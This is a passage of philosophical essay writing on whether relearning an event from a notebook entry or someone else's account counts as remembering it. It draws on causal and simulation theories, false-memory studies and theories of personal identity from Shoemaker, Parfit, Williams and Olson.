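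Langland-Hassan calls such traces "promiscuous", because many experiences can shape each trace, which can then support memories of many events. Martin and Deutscher assumed that traces were "monogamous", meaning that each came from one event and let the person remember only that event. On their view, it makes sense to ask whether the trace behind Ines's recollection came from Monday's deal or Tuesday's breakfast. If traces are promiscuous, it may have come partly from both, and partly from hundreds of older deals. Reading or hearing about an event also changes the network, so Álvarez sees no reason why relearning couldn't be one of the experiences that shape a trace and later produce a memory.

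A distributed causalist could reply that the remembered event must be at least one source of the trace. This requirement would exclude someone who had lost everything the event left behind. Álvarez objects that the reply requires each experience to have a distinct influence on the trace, and that we cannot pick out these influences in a distributed network.

The objection does not seem decisive, because Monday's deal could affect a pattern without having a separate place in it. Similarly, if we add 12, 5 and 3, we cannot find the 5 by looking at the total of 20, but the total would have been 15 without it. The reply may be too weak, though. If almost every experience changes the network slightly, someone could meet the reply's condition with a minute change left by the event, even if a friend's account supplied everything they seemed to remember.

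Ines does not satisfy even the weak condition, because she retained nothing of Monday after a night's sleep. She can still use patterns left by deals she made before her illness, which may explain why her picture of the counter is so good. Those patterns and the line in the notebook would together be enough to produce a convincing recollection. But she still does not remember the event, unless a distributed causalist is willing to stop requiring the event itself as a source.

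### Keeping relearning out with a belief

Langland-Hassan accepts promiscuous traces but still wants to exclude relearning. He compares traces to the scenery in a theatre, which can use the same kitchen set for every kitchen scene. A trace alone does not determine which event a person is remembering, so he looks for something else to connect the recollection to one particular event.

One candidate for the causal link is what he calls a one-off belief, the belief that one has experienced an event of a certain kind exactly once. He has cooked saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers it. He has made steel-cut oatmeal many times and can no longer remember the first time, though he could a few days afterwards. He can still picture making oatmeal at least as well as before, but he no longer believes he has made it only once. If cooking saag paneer produced such a belief, and he kept it until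 it helped produce the recollection, then the belief causally connects the cooking to the recollection. The images can come from other evenings in the same kitchen.

This cannot explain how people remember events they know they have experienced often, so Langland-Hassan adds a second possible link. Jonah locks his door, walks to the lift and wonders whether he locked it. Because he has just seen himself do it, he can briefly picture it with unusual ease, and this ease makes the picture feel familiar. Such feelings can mislead, as the psychologist Bruce Whittlesea found when he showed people a short list of words and then another word behind visual noise. When there was less noise, people read the word faster and were more likely to say wrongly that it had been on the list.

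On Langland-Hassan's account, Ines is not remembering, whichever of the six entries she read, because neither link holds in her case. She lost any one-off belief about Monday when she slept, and if the deal feels familiar on Tuesday afternoon, it is because she read about it at breakfast.

Álvarez replies that a person might lose the trace of an event but keep the one-off belief or the feeling of familiarity. If a friend then supplied the details, Langland-Hassan's conditions would count this relearning as remembering. The reply is hard to reconcile with Álvarez's own definition, on which someone who relearns an event has first forgotten *everything* they learned by experiencing it. A person who still believes they once had such an experience has not forgotten everything. His better point is that nobody has shown that memory routinely stores these beliefs and feelings. Langland-Hassan himself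 presents the two links as possibilities, and says that whether one-off beliefs provide the right sort of causation depends on how often people really use them.

### Experiencing an event through a report

In Markus Werning's trace minimalism, each event still has its own trace, but the trace holds almost no information. It is a sequence of activity in cells of the hippocampus, with no content of its own. When the person remembers, the sequence interacts with general knowledge stored in the cortex, and only then does a representation of the event form.

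This may not exclude Kent, even though he lost whatever trace the accident left, because Werning also thinks that people can form a trace by experiencing an event vicariously. To understand a vivid description, people seem to simulate some of what they would have seen, felt and done. Psychologists use the term "vicarious memories" for people's recollections of episodes they have heard about from other people's lives, and Werning wants his theory to count these as real memories.

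Álvarez applies this to Kent. If Gray describes the accident vividly enough, Kent experiences it vicariously, and the experience leaves a minimal trace. If that trace later helps to produce his recollection, he has what Werning's theory requires. Unusually, the vicarious memory is of something that happened to Kent himself.

A trace minimalist could block this by saying that vicarious memories must represent someone else as having the experience. Álvarez finds no reason for this restriction except a wish to exclude relearning. It would be odd if Gray's description could give a stranger a memory of Kent's accident but not give Kent one, just because he was the one in the car.

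Michaelian's objection to vicarious experience is more serious. He argues that someone who listens to a report experiences the report, not the event. Kent heard Gray's voice and imagined a collision, but the collision had happened long before. Bernecker made a similar point about his own version of Kent, who remembers what his friend told him. Álvarez answers that this counts against Werning's theory, not against his own claim about what follows from it. He is right, but his argument then has little force for anyone who shares Michaelian's doubt.

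Trace minimalism and simulation theory also give different results for Ines. "On Monday I agreed to take 40 crates" is hardly vivid, so she might read it without simulating much. A full page about the bargaining would be more likely to prompt a simulation, whether she or the witness had written it. A full page by the prankster could be just as vivid, but it is hard to see how it could give her an experience *of the deal*, even vicariously, when the prankster knew of no deal. Similarly, a novel that happens to match a real shipwreck does not let its readers experience that shipwreck.

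### Whether the line between right and wrong causes survives

Álvarez himself points out a problem for causal theorists who count relearning as remembering. Causal theories need to separate the right kind of causal chain from the wrong kind, and relearning is the standard example of the wrong kind. Bernecker calls excluding it "the basic problem" for the causal theory. A causal theory that includes relearning seems to lose the distinction it was supposed to explain. Simulation theorists avoid the problem because they never required a causal chain.

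The distinction would not disappear, though. Someone who counted Kent as remembering could still exclude the car-crash witness whose friend's suggestion was right by coincidence, and Roger when hypnosis merely made him believe whatever he heard. The new line would separate chains that carry information about the event from chains that don't. It would clearly enough separate the prankster's entry from the other five. But it would only distinguish between ways of being well informed about the past, and people can be well informed about past events from newspapers without remembering them.

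Álvarez would treat the intuitions that led Martin and Deutscher to exclude Kent as assumptions to investigate. He finds three: that remembering gives a person first-hand information, that it is a special way of retaining information, and that people who remember are right about where their information came from. Ines's recollection on Tuesday afternoon goes against all three. If she read the witness's entry, she has been wrong about its source twice, first in thinking that she wrote the line and later in thinking that she remembers the deal.

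Nobody can do without intuitions entirely. Langland-Hassan points out that scientists could not study remembering unless all sides agreed on some clear examples of it. Simulation theorists also need such examples to show that the system they describe is the one responsible for remembering. They rely on our ordinary judgement to pick out these examples, so they need to explain why that judgement is worthless in Kent's case.

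Another reason to separate the cases, whatever we call them, is that they differ as evidence. Suppose the supplier says the deal was for 60 crates, and the witness and Ines both say 40. If Ines has kept a trace of Monday, two sources contradict the supplier. If she has only the witness's entry, there is one, and counting her separately would be a mistake, however sincere and accurate she is. A simulation theorist can recognise this difference too, by distinguishing memories that provide independent evidence from memories that don't. The dispute would then be partly about whether to call both "remembering".

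### What happens when relatives supply the past

Psychologists have given people written accounts of their own childhoods and asked what they remember. Loftus and Pickrell did this to test whether a false account could produce a false memory. Their study also included true accounts, which have received much less attention. The true accounts are accurate third-party entries but not forgeries, because the participants knew a relative had supplied them.

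The researchers recruited 24 people aged 18 to 53, each with a parent, sibling or other close relative who knew about their childhood. The relative described three events from when the participant was between four and six. The researchers added a made-up story about getting lost in a shopping mall or large store, using details from the relative about where the family shopped. Participants read all four accounts in a booklet and wrote down what they remembered. They then had two interviews, one to two weeks apart.

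People remembered something about 49 of the 72 true events, or 68 percent, and this figure stayed the same from the booklet to the last interview. Seven of the 24 people at first remembered the false event fully or partly, and six still did in the interviews. Five of the people who accepted the false event rated their true memories as clearer on average. They gave the true memories an average of 6.3 out of 10 in both interviews, while their average for the false one rose from 2.8 to 3.6.

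In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people. They excluded another 63 because a relative thought the person might really have got lost in a shopping centre. Trained coders judged that 35 percent of participants had a full or partial false memory. According to Dawson, the figure for true events was 87.1 percent.

*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reviews this and several similar studies. Ira Hyman and colleagues used unusual false events, such as spilling a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding. Kimberley Wade and colleagues edited participants' childhood photographs into a picture of a hot-air balloon ride, and Johnson and colleagues did the same with a Viking ship ride.

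| Study | Participants | True events recalled, first and last time asked | False event recalled, first and last time asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loftus and Pickrell | 24 | 68%, 68% | 29%, 25% |
| Hyman and colleagues, second study | 51 | 89%, 95% | 0%, 25% |
| Wade and colleagues | 20 | 93%, 97% | 35%, 50% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 20 | 87%, 95% | 20%, 40% |
| Murphy and colleagues | 123 | 87% (last time only) | 35% (last time only) |

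The true-event figures may overstate how much people remember of their childhoods, because a written account can produce an apparent recollection with no trace of the event behind it, as the false-event figures show. As a rough calculation, suppose that a true account of a completely forgotten event produces an apparent recollection 25 percent of the time, as the false one did in the 1995 study. Then, of the 49 recollections from 72 true events, about 41 would come from surviving traces and about 8 from the accounts alone. Those 8 would be like Ines's, accurate but built from someone else's words.

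The assumption behind this calculation is shaky because the rate depends heavily on the event. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, lists a study of 20 young people in which 15 percent formed at least a partial false memory of being lost in a mall and none formed one of having an enema. In another study it lists, false recollections rose from 12 to 36 percent when the researchers asked people to imagine the event instead of just thinking about it. A true story probably fits what a person already knows about their childhood better than an invented one, so it might be easier to form a memory from.

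Hyman's second study comes closest to testing relearning. In the first interview, participants could not remember 23 of the 205 true events their parents had described. By the third, they had produced memories of 13 of these 23, or 57 percent. They had also produced memories of 13 of the 51 false events, or 25 percent, after recalling none at first. The higher rate for true events could mean that the accounts and repeated questions revived some memory traces. It could also mean that people found it easier to imagine an ordinary family event than punch being spilled at a wedding.

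### The dispute over what counts as a false memory

Coders in the Irish study counted more memories than the participants themselves did. Drouin and colleagues report that only 14 percent of participants said they remembered getting lost, while another 52 percent, like Ines at breakfast, believed it had happened but didn't remember it. Participants said they remembered 75 percent of the true events, again fewer than the coders counted.

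In *Interrogating Judgements of False Memory*, Andrews and Brewin reexamined the transcripts of the 43 people whom the coders had judged to have false memories, looking for six details from the made-up story, such as crying and getting help from an elderly woman. On average, people explicitly recalled fewer than two. Twenty percent of those judged to have full false memories did not recall being lost at all, nor did 58 percent of those judged to have partial ones. Half of the 43 described experiences that differed from the made-up event and might really have happened. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate of false memories could be as low as 4 percent.

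In *Still Lost in the Mall*, Wade, Loftus and others replied that people reconstruct all their memories, so false ones will contain pieces of real experience. Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, objected to the choice of the six details, which included the child's age. Nobody with a full false memory had mentioned the age, yet counting details gave it as much weight as getting lost. Szojka (2025), in *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind?*, pointed out that getting lost is common enough for some participants to have experienced something similar. A Royal Holloway press release, *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, presents half of the group as having actually been lost before, while Andrews and Brewin's abstract calls their experiences only "potentially true".

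Both sides have a point. Someone who recalls getting lost on a different occasion has not formed an entirely new memory of the researchers' story. But their memory may still be false if they now place that experience in a shop where it did not happen. If a relative had forgotten a real incident that matched the story, the researchers would have invented a true account without realising it.

For relearning, the false-memory rate matters less than the difficulty of establishing it. Even with complete transcripts, researchers could not agree on which details came from the supplied story, which from a real event and which from general knowledge about shops and crying children. That story was meant to be false. The problem is harder when the account is true, because we would expect matching details whether they came from a surviving trace or from reading the account.

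### Childhood memories from family stories

Álvarez thinks that many healthy people may have relearned parts of their childhoods. Adults' earliest memories usually date from between the ages of two and a half and three and a half, and most of what happens at that age is later forgotten. He cites research by Haden and colleagues describing how parents constantly talk with their children about the past. A woman who reports something that happened when she was three may have forgotten it, heard about it from her parents, and then forgotten that they told her. Since nothing is wrong with her brain, a simulation theorist has little reason to deny that she remembers the event.

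Sutton and Windhorst describe someone who knows only from family stories that a bee stung them at 18 months. They classify this as factual memory, because the person cannot recall the sting itself. After enough retellings, the person might come to picture the garden and the pain and seem to remember them, as Kent might if he firmly believed Gray. Parents' conversations could also strengthen a trace that would otherwise have faded, in which case the child has not relearned anything.

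The studies of supplied accounts provide little evidence about relearning. Loftus and Pickrell asked relatives not to choose events from family "folklore", and Murphy and colleagues asked them to leave out anything the family often talked about. These were sensible precautions against participants merely repeating a familiar story, but they also excluded the events most likely to be relearned.

### Telling a revived trace from a new recollection

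To separate the two, researchers would need to know a detail of the event that the account leaves out and that participants could not work out. They could ask adults to pack a parcel with a stranger in a laboratory, randomly assigning half to use red string and half to use blue. Some months later, they would select the people who said they remembered nothing about it. Half of these would read a true account of the packing, written by someone else, that did not mention the string. The rest would read no account but would answer the same questions. A third group, who had never packed a parcel, would read the account as if it were about them.

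After a few more weeks, the researchers would ask everyone what they remembered, and then what colour the string was. If people's recollections came only from the account, about half of those who had packed a parcel would guess the right colour. Suppose that 200 of them now seemed to remember the packing and 130 named the right colour. The best estimate would be that 60 had kept the colour and 140 had guessed, 70 of them correctly. The researchers would compare them with the people who got no account to see whether reading it had helped to revive the trace, since repeated questions alone might do so. They would use the third group to see how often the account produced a recollection by itself.

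This would still not identify which 60 people had kept the colour. A person might also have forgotten the string but kept a trace of exactly what the account mentions, so the researchers would do better to vary several details. They could also vary the author, basing some accounts on what the participant had said just after the packing and others on what the stranger had seen. If the accounts contained the same information, Martin and Deutscher would expect both kinds to revive a surviving trace equally well.

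No result would settle whether exclusionism is true. A follower of Martin and Deutscher would say that only the people with a revived trace remember packing the parcel, not those who built a recollection from the account. A simulation theorist could accept the same results and say that both groups remember it, as long as their recollections are accurate and come from a system that usually gets the past right.

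## Whether a supplied entry connects a person to their earlier self

If the supplier asks Ines to pay for 40 crates, he needs her to be the person who ordered them, though he may not care whether she remembers doing so. But on theories descended from Locke's, memories and similar mental links are part of what makes someone the same person over time. If such a theory is right, a line in the notebook might help make Ines the same person as Monday's buyer, as well as inform her about that buyer.

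### Butler's objection

In the eighteenth century, Bishop Joseph Butler argued against Locke that "consciousness of personal identity presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity" (quoted in Shoemaker 1970, *Persons and Their Pasts*). Butler compared this with knowledge, which presupposes truth and so cannot make anything true.

Schechtman illustrates the difficulty with someone who sincerely claims to remember leading the Norman army at the Battle of Hastings. Few people would conclude that this person is William the Conqueror, because a theory of identity has to rely on real memories and this one is a delusion. But the reason it is a delusion seems to be that the person isn't William. So we have to know who is identical with whom before we can pick out the real memories, which means we can't use those memories to establish identity.

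### Quasi-memory

Shoemaker's answer was to replace memory with a weaker notion that leaves open who had the experience. The philosopher Derek Parfit states it most simply. According to Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, a person has an accurate quasi-memory of a past experience if:

1. The person seems to remember having an experience.
2. Someone did have this experience.
3. The apparent memory depends causally, in the right kind of way, on that experience.

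Replacing "someone" in clause 2 with "the same person" would give a definition of ordinary memory. In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning in Venice striking both a bell tower and the funnel of a tugboat. Paul says that he saw this happen, and he has kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane should conclude that she quasi-remembers Paul's experience, not that she is Paul. Roache (2006) makes the general point in *A defence of quasi-memory* that a quasi-memory of doing something lets a person infer only that somebody did it, which leaves open whether it was them.

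Clause 3 could make the account circular again if we could recognise the right kind of cause only by checking that it had stayed within one person. Shoemaker thinks there is another way. Suppose surgeons transplant Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and the resulting man, Brownson, seems to remember Brown's life. From what we know about brains, we can infer that Brownson would seem to remember different things if Brown's life had gone differently. This establishes the causal link without assuming that Brownson is Brown, and Shoemaker then uses the link to argue that he is.

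Not everyone accepts quasi-memory. Daniel Morgan thinks it is a mistake to suppose that anyone could have a memory-like relation to somebody else's past. John McDowell argues that even the newer theories face an objection like Butler's, but *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) criticises his argument.

Even if the notion makes sense, Ines has no quasi-memory of the deal at breakfast, because she doesn't yet seem to remember anything. By the afternoon, when she pictures the handshake, she meets clauses 1 and 2 but not clause 3. Shoemaker excludes knowledge that people infer from diaries, photographs or rock strata. In a footnote he also excludes cases like that of Kent, who got his own account of an accident back from Gray. The returned report works in the same way. On Shoemaker's version, no entry can by itself give Ines a quasi-memory of the deal. An entry could connect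 her to Monday's buyer only on a theory that accepts other kinds of cause or links other than memory, and Parfit accepts both.

### Charles and Guy Fawkes

Bernard Williams's best-known case suggests that the cause of a record matters even when every detail is right. In the 1950s he described a man called Charles who suddenly claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, one of the conspirators who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Everything Charles says that historians can check is correct, and the rest fits what they know. But the same thing could happen at the same time to his brother Robert. The brothers are two people, so they cannot both be Guy Fawkes, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Williams concluded that neither of them is. He also thought that Charles would have no better claim without Robert, because all he would have in his favour is a perfect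 match, which somebody else could have too.

Shoemaker quotes the logical point behind the case. Identity is a one-one relation, so at most one person today can be Guy Fawkes, but any number of people could sincerely make memory claims that exactly fit his life.

The same is true of notebooks. Suppose a printer makes 499 perfect copies of Ines's notebook and leaves them beside the beds of 499 strangers who have the same illness and similar handwriting. The next morning, 500 people read that they agreed on Monday to take 40 crates. Every copy is equally accurate, but only one reader made the deal. A more detailed record would not help, because the printer could copy the extra details too.

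One apparent memory can also match many different pasts. Shoemaker first considers quasi-memory without clause 3, where an apparent memory only has to match some experience that somebody had, and finds that it would provide very little knowledge. If somebody quasi-remembered a stone rolling down a hill, their apparent memory might join one person's view of a stone rolling down the top half of one hill to another person's view of a different stone rolling down the bottom half of another hill. With clause 3, we could in principle trace the apparent memory back to a particular event.

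Clause 3 also rules out Charles and Robert, provided that nothing in Guy Fawkes's life led to what they say. It does not rule out the strangers, because every copy of a line that Ines wrote goes back to her experience. Shoemaker therefore adds that the causal chain must not have branched. In the first edition of his book, Parfit similarly required that no *different person* also be psychologically continuous with the earlier one. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (1993), he acknowledges that this seems circular, because we would need to know who counts as a different person before we could apply it. The corrected edition requires only that the continuity "has not taken a 'branching' form".

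Oddly, ruling out branching means that the notebook might help to make Ines Monday's buyer if the printer stays at home, but not if he makes his copies, although nothing about Ines is different. Williams thought that whether somebody is a certain earlier person should depend only on how those two are related, but Robert Nozick disagreed. *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (2014), part of a dissertation on personal identity, describes his theory that the same person is whoever continues the earlier one most closely, as long as they are close enough and clearly closer than anybody else. Ines has her own brain and habits as well as the notebook, so she would be a much closer continuer than the strangers.

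Parfit concludes instead that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter, not identity. One earlier person could have these relations with several later ones. If a criminal divided into two people, Parfit thinks both could deserve punishment, but at that point he leaves open whether each should serve the full 20 years or only ten. If Monday's buyer had really divided, the supplier would similarly have to ask whether each resulting person owed the full bill or half of it.

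### Normal, reliable or any cause

According to Parfit's Psychological Criterion, somebody today is the same person as somebody in the past if there is psychological continuity between them, it has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched. This continuity consists of overlapping chains of direct connections, which include memories, links between intentions and the later acts that carry them out, and beliefs, desires or other psychological features that a person continues to have. So a line such as "Clear the back room for 40 crates" might link Ines to Monday's buyer by leading her to carry out Monday's plan, even if she never seems to remember making it.

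Parfit gives three readings of "the right kind of cause". On the Narrow reading it must be the normal cause, which for memory includes the continued existence of the brain. On the Wide reading it can be any reliable cause, and on the Widest reading it can be any cause.

Parfit illustrates the wrong kind of cause with a case of relearning. He imagines that a climbing accident knocks him unconscious and erases his last few experiences before the fall, including hearing his companion shout. The companion later tells him what he shouted, and years afterwards Parfit seems to remember hearing it. Parfit uses this case to explain the normal cause, but allowing any cause would not obviously make this a real memory. The companion knew what he had shouted because he had shouted it, so Parfit's experience of hearing it played no part in causing the apparent memory.

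"Any cause" could mean that anything may put the right thought into Ines's head, in which case the prankster's line would connect her to her earlier self. Parfit's definition of quasi-memory counts against this, because clause 3 still requires the apparent memory to depend on the experience, and the Widest reading relaxes the rule about *how* it depends. But his defence of that reading supports counting the prankster's line. He compares an unreliable cause of continuity to a treatment that usually fails but completely cures a few patients, and says that for those patients only the effect matters. If so, it is hard to see why a lucky invention with the same effect should be any worse. Perhaps the best answer is that continuity is itself partly causal, so a mere coincidence does not have the same effect, just as a treatment does not cure a patient who happens to recover on the day it is given.

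*The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* separates these interpretations and rejects the one that needs no causal link to the earlier person. In one of its cases, our distant descendants create a duplicate of every possible person. One duplicate is exactly like Francis Bacon shortly before his death, but it would have been the same if Bacon had never lived, so it isn't Bacon. Like the lucky invention, the duplicate matches the original without being caused by it.

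Daniel Kolak and Raymond Martin, whom the chapter criticises, try to show that identity doesn't require causation. They imagine that the universe flickers off and on at every instant, and that a randomising device produces countless possible continuations and keeps only those that fit what came before. This case may still involve causation, since what the device keeps depends on the previous instant. Similarly, if the prankster had written 100 invented lines and the witness had crossed out all the false ones, the line about the crates would have survived because of the deal.

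Suppose for now that reading an entry can provide a connection at all. The readings then give these results:

| Entry | Normal cause | Any reliable cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own entry | No | Yes, if Ines records her deals carefully | Yes |
| Copy | No | Yes, if the assistant can be relied on to copy damaged pages | Yes |
| Returned report | No | Yes, if the colleague can be relied on to write down what she says | Yes |
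| Witness's entry | No | Only through her decision to agree, and if he regularly watches her deals | Only through her decision to agree |
| Inference | No | Only through her decision to agree, and if invoices are a good guide to her deals | Only through her decision to agree |
| Lucky invention | No | No | No |

The middle column's entries for the copy and the returned report are less certain than they look, because Parfit doesn't say how reliable a cause has to be. According to the dissertation chapter, a cause becomes less reliable each time it depends on somebody's decision. The assistant could have thrown the damaged page away, and the colleague could have forgotten about the notebook.

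Whether the witness's entry connects Ines to her earlier self depends on what kind of connection is required. Ines decided to take 40 crates and said so, the witness heard her, and she now believes his line. This chain runs from her mind on Monday to her mind on Tuesday. But a similar chain runs from her decision to the supplier's belief that she ordered 40 crates, and nobody would say that this helps make the supplier the same person as Monday's buyer. The line also comes from the witness's experience. Jane's quasi-memory of the lightning connects her to Paul because the experience was his, so the witness's line might at best connect Ines to the witness.

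A connection through writing may also be too indirect, even if the writing is Ines's own. In the dissertation chapter's example, the duplicate of Bacon finds something the real Bacon wrote and carries out an intention expressed in it. The chapter argues that this would not make him Bacon, because the writing doesn't explain why he exists or why he resembles Bacon. Similarly, an executor who follows a will does not take over part of the dead person's identity. Parfit says that after his death people may remember his life and act on his advice. He classes these as less direct relations, which remain when the more direct ones have ended.

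Parfit also describes a case very close to Ines's. He had taken sleeping pills that let him stay awake for an hour but left him with no memory of the second half-hour. If he solved a practical problem during that time, he had to write himself a letter, as if to somebody else, and leave it where he was bound to see it. He once found such a letter under his razor. Parfit says that the person who wakes up is not psychologically continuous with the person who wrote the letter, only with himself half an hour before writing it. This is surprising if any cause of continuity will do, since the letter carries his intention through the night, but Parfit requires many connections and the letter provides only one.

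### How many connections are enough

Parfit says that a person today might have several thousand direct connections to the same person yesterday, or only one. One would not be enough. He suggests that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half of what it is in the lives of nearly all actual people, and he calls this strong connectedness.

In the original story, Ines still has her memories from before her illness. These probably supply more than half the usual connections, so Parfit's theory would count her as the same person from one day to the next even without the notebook. Shoemaker's definition makes that conclusion easier to reach, because it counts two mental states as connected if both are connected to a third. Ines on Monday and Ines on Tuesday both remember her life before the illness, so they are connected through it.

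Suppose that the illness has worsened and only Ines's habits and skills survive the night, so whether she has enough connections depends on the notebook. To illustrate with invented numbers, let the usual number of daily connections be 1,000, so that Ines needs 500. Her habits and skills provide 300. Another 150 run through entries she wrote herself, 100 through copies and returned reports, and 150 through witnesses' entries.

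| What we count | Connections added | Running total | At least 500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits and skills | 300 | 300 | No |
| Her own entries | 150 | 450 | No |
| Copies and returned reports | 100 | 550 | Yes |
| Witnesses' entries | 150 | 700 | Yes |

If only normal causes count, she has 300 connections and is not the same person as Monday's buyer. If any reliable cause counts, she has 550 if the assistant and the colleague are reliable enough, and 450 otherwise. If any cause counts, she has at least 550, and 700 if the witnesses' entries qualify. With these numbers, she passes only if copies and returned reports count, and the witnesses' entries don't affect the result. If only 50 connections ran through her own entries, the totals would be 300, 350, 450 and 600, and she would pass only if the witnesses' entries counted.

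The line about the crates is a very weak link by itself. Removing it would lower the total from 550 to 549. Parfit says a few stray quasi-memories, such as Jane's of Venice, do not count under his criterion, and he compares the many connections in an ordinary life to the overlapping strands of a rope. Shoemaker makes a similar point by imagining that people store memories in their blood, so a transfusion sometimes gives the patient a few of the donor's memories. The patient does not become the donor, and the donor's memories are like a small tributary joining a river. But Shoemaker thinks the tributary would be the main stream if the donor's memories outnumbered the patient's own.

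A whole class of entries can still decide the case. Suppose that 60 of the 100 connections in the third row run through copies, and that one night the assistant has flu and copies nothing. If we do not count the witnesses, the total falls to 490. Taken literally, the theory then implies that, because an assistant was ill, Tuesday's Ines is not the person who made Monday's deal. Parfit would not take the threshold so literally, since he says we cannot plausibly define exactly how many connections are enough. In borderline cases, he thinks, we can know all the facts about the connections even though the question "Is this the same person?" has no answer. He may be right, but this gives little help to a supplier who has to decide whom to bill.

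Another drawback of counting connections is that it leaves out whatever else is in the notebook. The dissertation chapter measures connectedness by how much of the *earlier* person survives in the later one. It points out that somebody who has kept half of their earlier characteristics might have gained nothing since, about as much as they lost, or vastly more. If the prankster adds 5,000 invented lines to the notebook and Ines believes them all, she still has 550 of the 1,000 connections and still passes, although most of what she now believes about her past is false. Parfit's threshold doesn't count the false entries against her, which seems too generous.

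### Whom "I" refers to

Bernecker answers Butler with the distinction he applies to transplanted traces. Only memories that refer to the rememberer presuppose personal identity. Ines, for example, could remember that the seller wrote down 40 without this implying anything about who she is. Because memory does not always presuppose identity, Bernecker concludes that we can define identity in terms of memory without circularity.

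Schechtman (2011), in *Memory and identity*, accepts that some memories don't presuppose identity but denies that Bernecker has shown this about the memories that theories of identity rely on. Bernecker concedes in his reply that if a person divided in two, the first-person memories that both halves inherited would not count as quasi-memories, because they would not be true. He still rejects her conclusion, partly because of a patient, R.B., who for a time knew his past without feeling that it was his. But the concession leaves mainly third-person memories to pass from one person to another, and these are poorly suited to connecting anyone in particular to Monday's buyer, because the accountant knows that Ines agreed to take 40 crates just as well as she does.

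"I" ordinarily refers to the writer, which would make the witness's line false, but some kinds of writing follow a different rule. When a speechwriter puts "I" in a minister's speech, it means the minister. Perhaps "I" in a private notebook means the owner, whoever writes the entry. Under this rule the witness's line is true, and it stays true when one of the 499 strangers reads a copy, because it is still about Ines. The stranger's mistake is to think that she herself is the owner.

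So before Ines can conclude from the line that "*I* agreed", she has to identify herself as the notebook's owner. According to Shoemaker, somebody who accurately remembers shouting, from the inside, cannot be wrong about who shouted. But somebody who remembers seeing a person blush in a mirror, and takes that person to be themselves, might have seen their twin. The notebook is like the mirror. Even if what Ines reads is accurate about the owner, she could still be wrong to think she is the owner. This applies to her own entry as much as to the witness's.

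Butler's objection therefore applies to the page too. "I agreed" is true of its reader only if she is already the person who made the deal, so its truth cannot be what makes her that person. If the witness had written "Ines agreed" instead, the line would presuppose nothing about the reader, but it would not single her out either.

Parfit could reply that the line doesn't have to connect Ines to the buyer by itself. Even if Jane's apparent memory of the lightning presents her as the one who saw it, she can set that aside and conclude only that somebody saw it. Ines could likewise conclude from the line only that somebody agreed to take 40 crates. Whether she was that person would then depend on all her connections to Monday and on how they came about. This avoids the circularity, but only by giving up the idea that the word "I" in the notebook helps to connect her to the buyer.

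### If people are bodies

On another view, psychological connections don't determine whether someone is the same person. *Personal Identity*, an encyclopedia article, describes having the same body as one of the two main answers to what does. The philosopher Eric Olson defends a view of this kind, on which each of us is a human animal. An animal that goes to sleep on Monday is the same animal on Tuesday as long as its life continues, whatever it has forgotten. Ines is therefore Monday's buyer even in the worsened version of her illness, whether she has 300 connections or none. The strangers are different animals, so they are not Monday's buyer however much they read.

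This view is similar to what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, which requires that enough of the earlier person's brain survives as the brain of a living person. The two views might have different implications if surgeons put Ines's brain into another body, but they have the same implications for notebooks.

Williams's argument for a bodily view relies on fear of pain. In Parfit's version, a surgeon tells a prisoner that he will hurt him. While the prisoner is in pain, the surgeon will remove his memories, then give him apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and finally Napoleon's character. None of these changes seems to give the prisoner a reason to expect that the pain will stop or that somebody else will feel it. Similarly, if Ines learned on Monday evening that a dentist would pull one of her teeth on Tuesday, she would probably dread it. It would not comfort her to hear that she would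 have forgotten Monday by then, or that somebody was going to burn the notebook.

Parfit replies by imagining a range of operations, each replacing slightly more of his cells with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo. At the far end, surgeons destroy his brain and body and build a replica of her. Nobody would say that the replica is Parfit. But it is hard to believe that there is an exact point at which replacing a few more cells determines whether he survives, so Parfit concludes that in the middle cases there is no answer to whether he has survived. This is a good argument against the view that bodily identity must always hold completely or not at all. It doesn't help with the notebook, though, because none of Ines's cells are replaced overnight.

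Parfit himself later moved closer to the bodily view. Olson (2015) quotes his formulation that a future person will be him if that person is uniquely psychologically continuous with him and the continuity has its normal cause, "enough of the same brain". Parfit combined this with the claim that each of us is the part of a human being that does the thinking. Olson argues that this claim contradicts any theory that bases identity on psychological continuity, including Parfit's own. If continuity must run through the brain, a written entry cannot provide it, even one that Ines wrote, whether or not Olson's objection succeeds.

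A bodily theorist can still think the notebook matters a great deal to Ines, since without it she would not know to expect a delivery or a bill. She could learn about the bill just as well from a line the witness wrote as from one she wrote herself, and she would owe the money even if the notebook had burned.

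## Feeling that a memory is one's own, and being told who one is

If people are human animals, Ines is the person who made Monday's purchase whether or not she opens her notebook. She might still read about the buyer as she would about a stranger, and feel that she is paying somebody else's bill. Some philosophers think this matters to identity too, because a past becomes a person's own partly through how the person relates to it, and not only through where the record of it came from.

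### A past that felt like someone else's

Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe R.B., a 43-year-old engineer whose head was injured in 2002 when a car hit him on his bike. About two months after leaving hospital, he could recall at will scenes from long before the accident, such as a family day at the beach or studying with friends at MIT. Other people confirmed these events. But the beach scene seemed to him like "a photo of someone else's vacation". He said he did not "own" such memories, though he did own the fact that he had a degree from MIT, perhaps just because it was rational to accept it.

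Memories he had formed since the injury felt like his own. The older ones came to feel like his one at a time, in no order he could make out, and after about eight months they all did. Until then, the missing feeling also affected his emotions. He had to learn to walk again, but he felt no loss, because "it wasn't 'me' who once could walk".

Klein and Nichols conclude that a person can remember an event without the sense that it happened to them. They suggest that some mechanism in the brain normally puts the self into a remembered scene, using a special concept that people express with the word "I". In an example they adapt from the philosopher John Perry, Hector learns that a bear is about to attack Hector, but he will not act appropriately unless he also thinks "I am Hector". R.B. knew that R.B. had been on the beach, but on this reading his memory of the beach lacked this concept.

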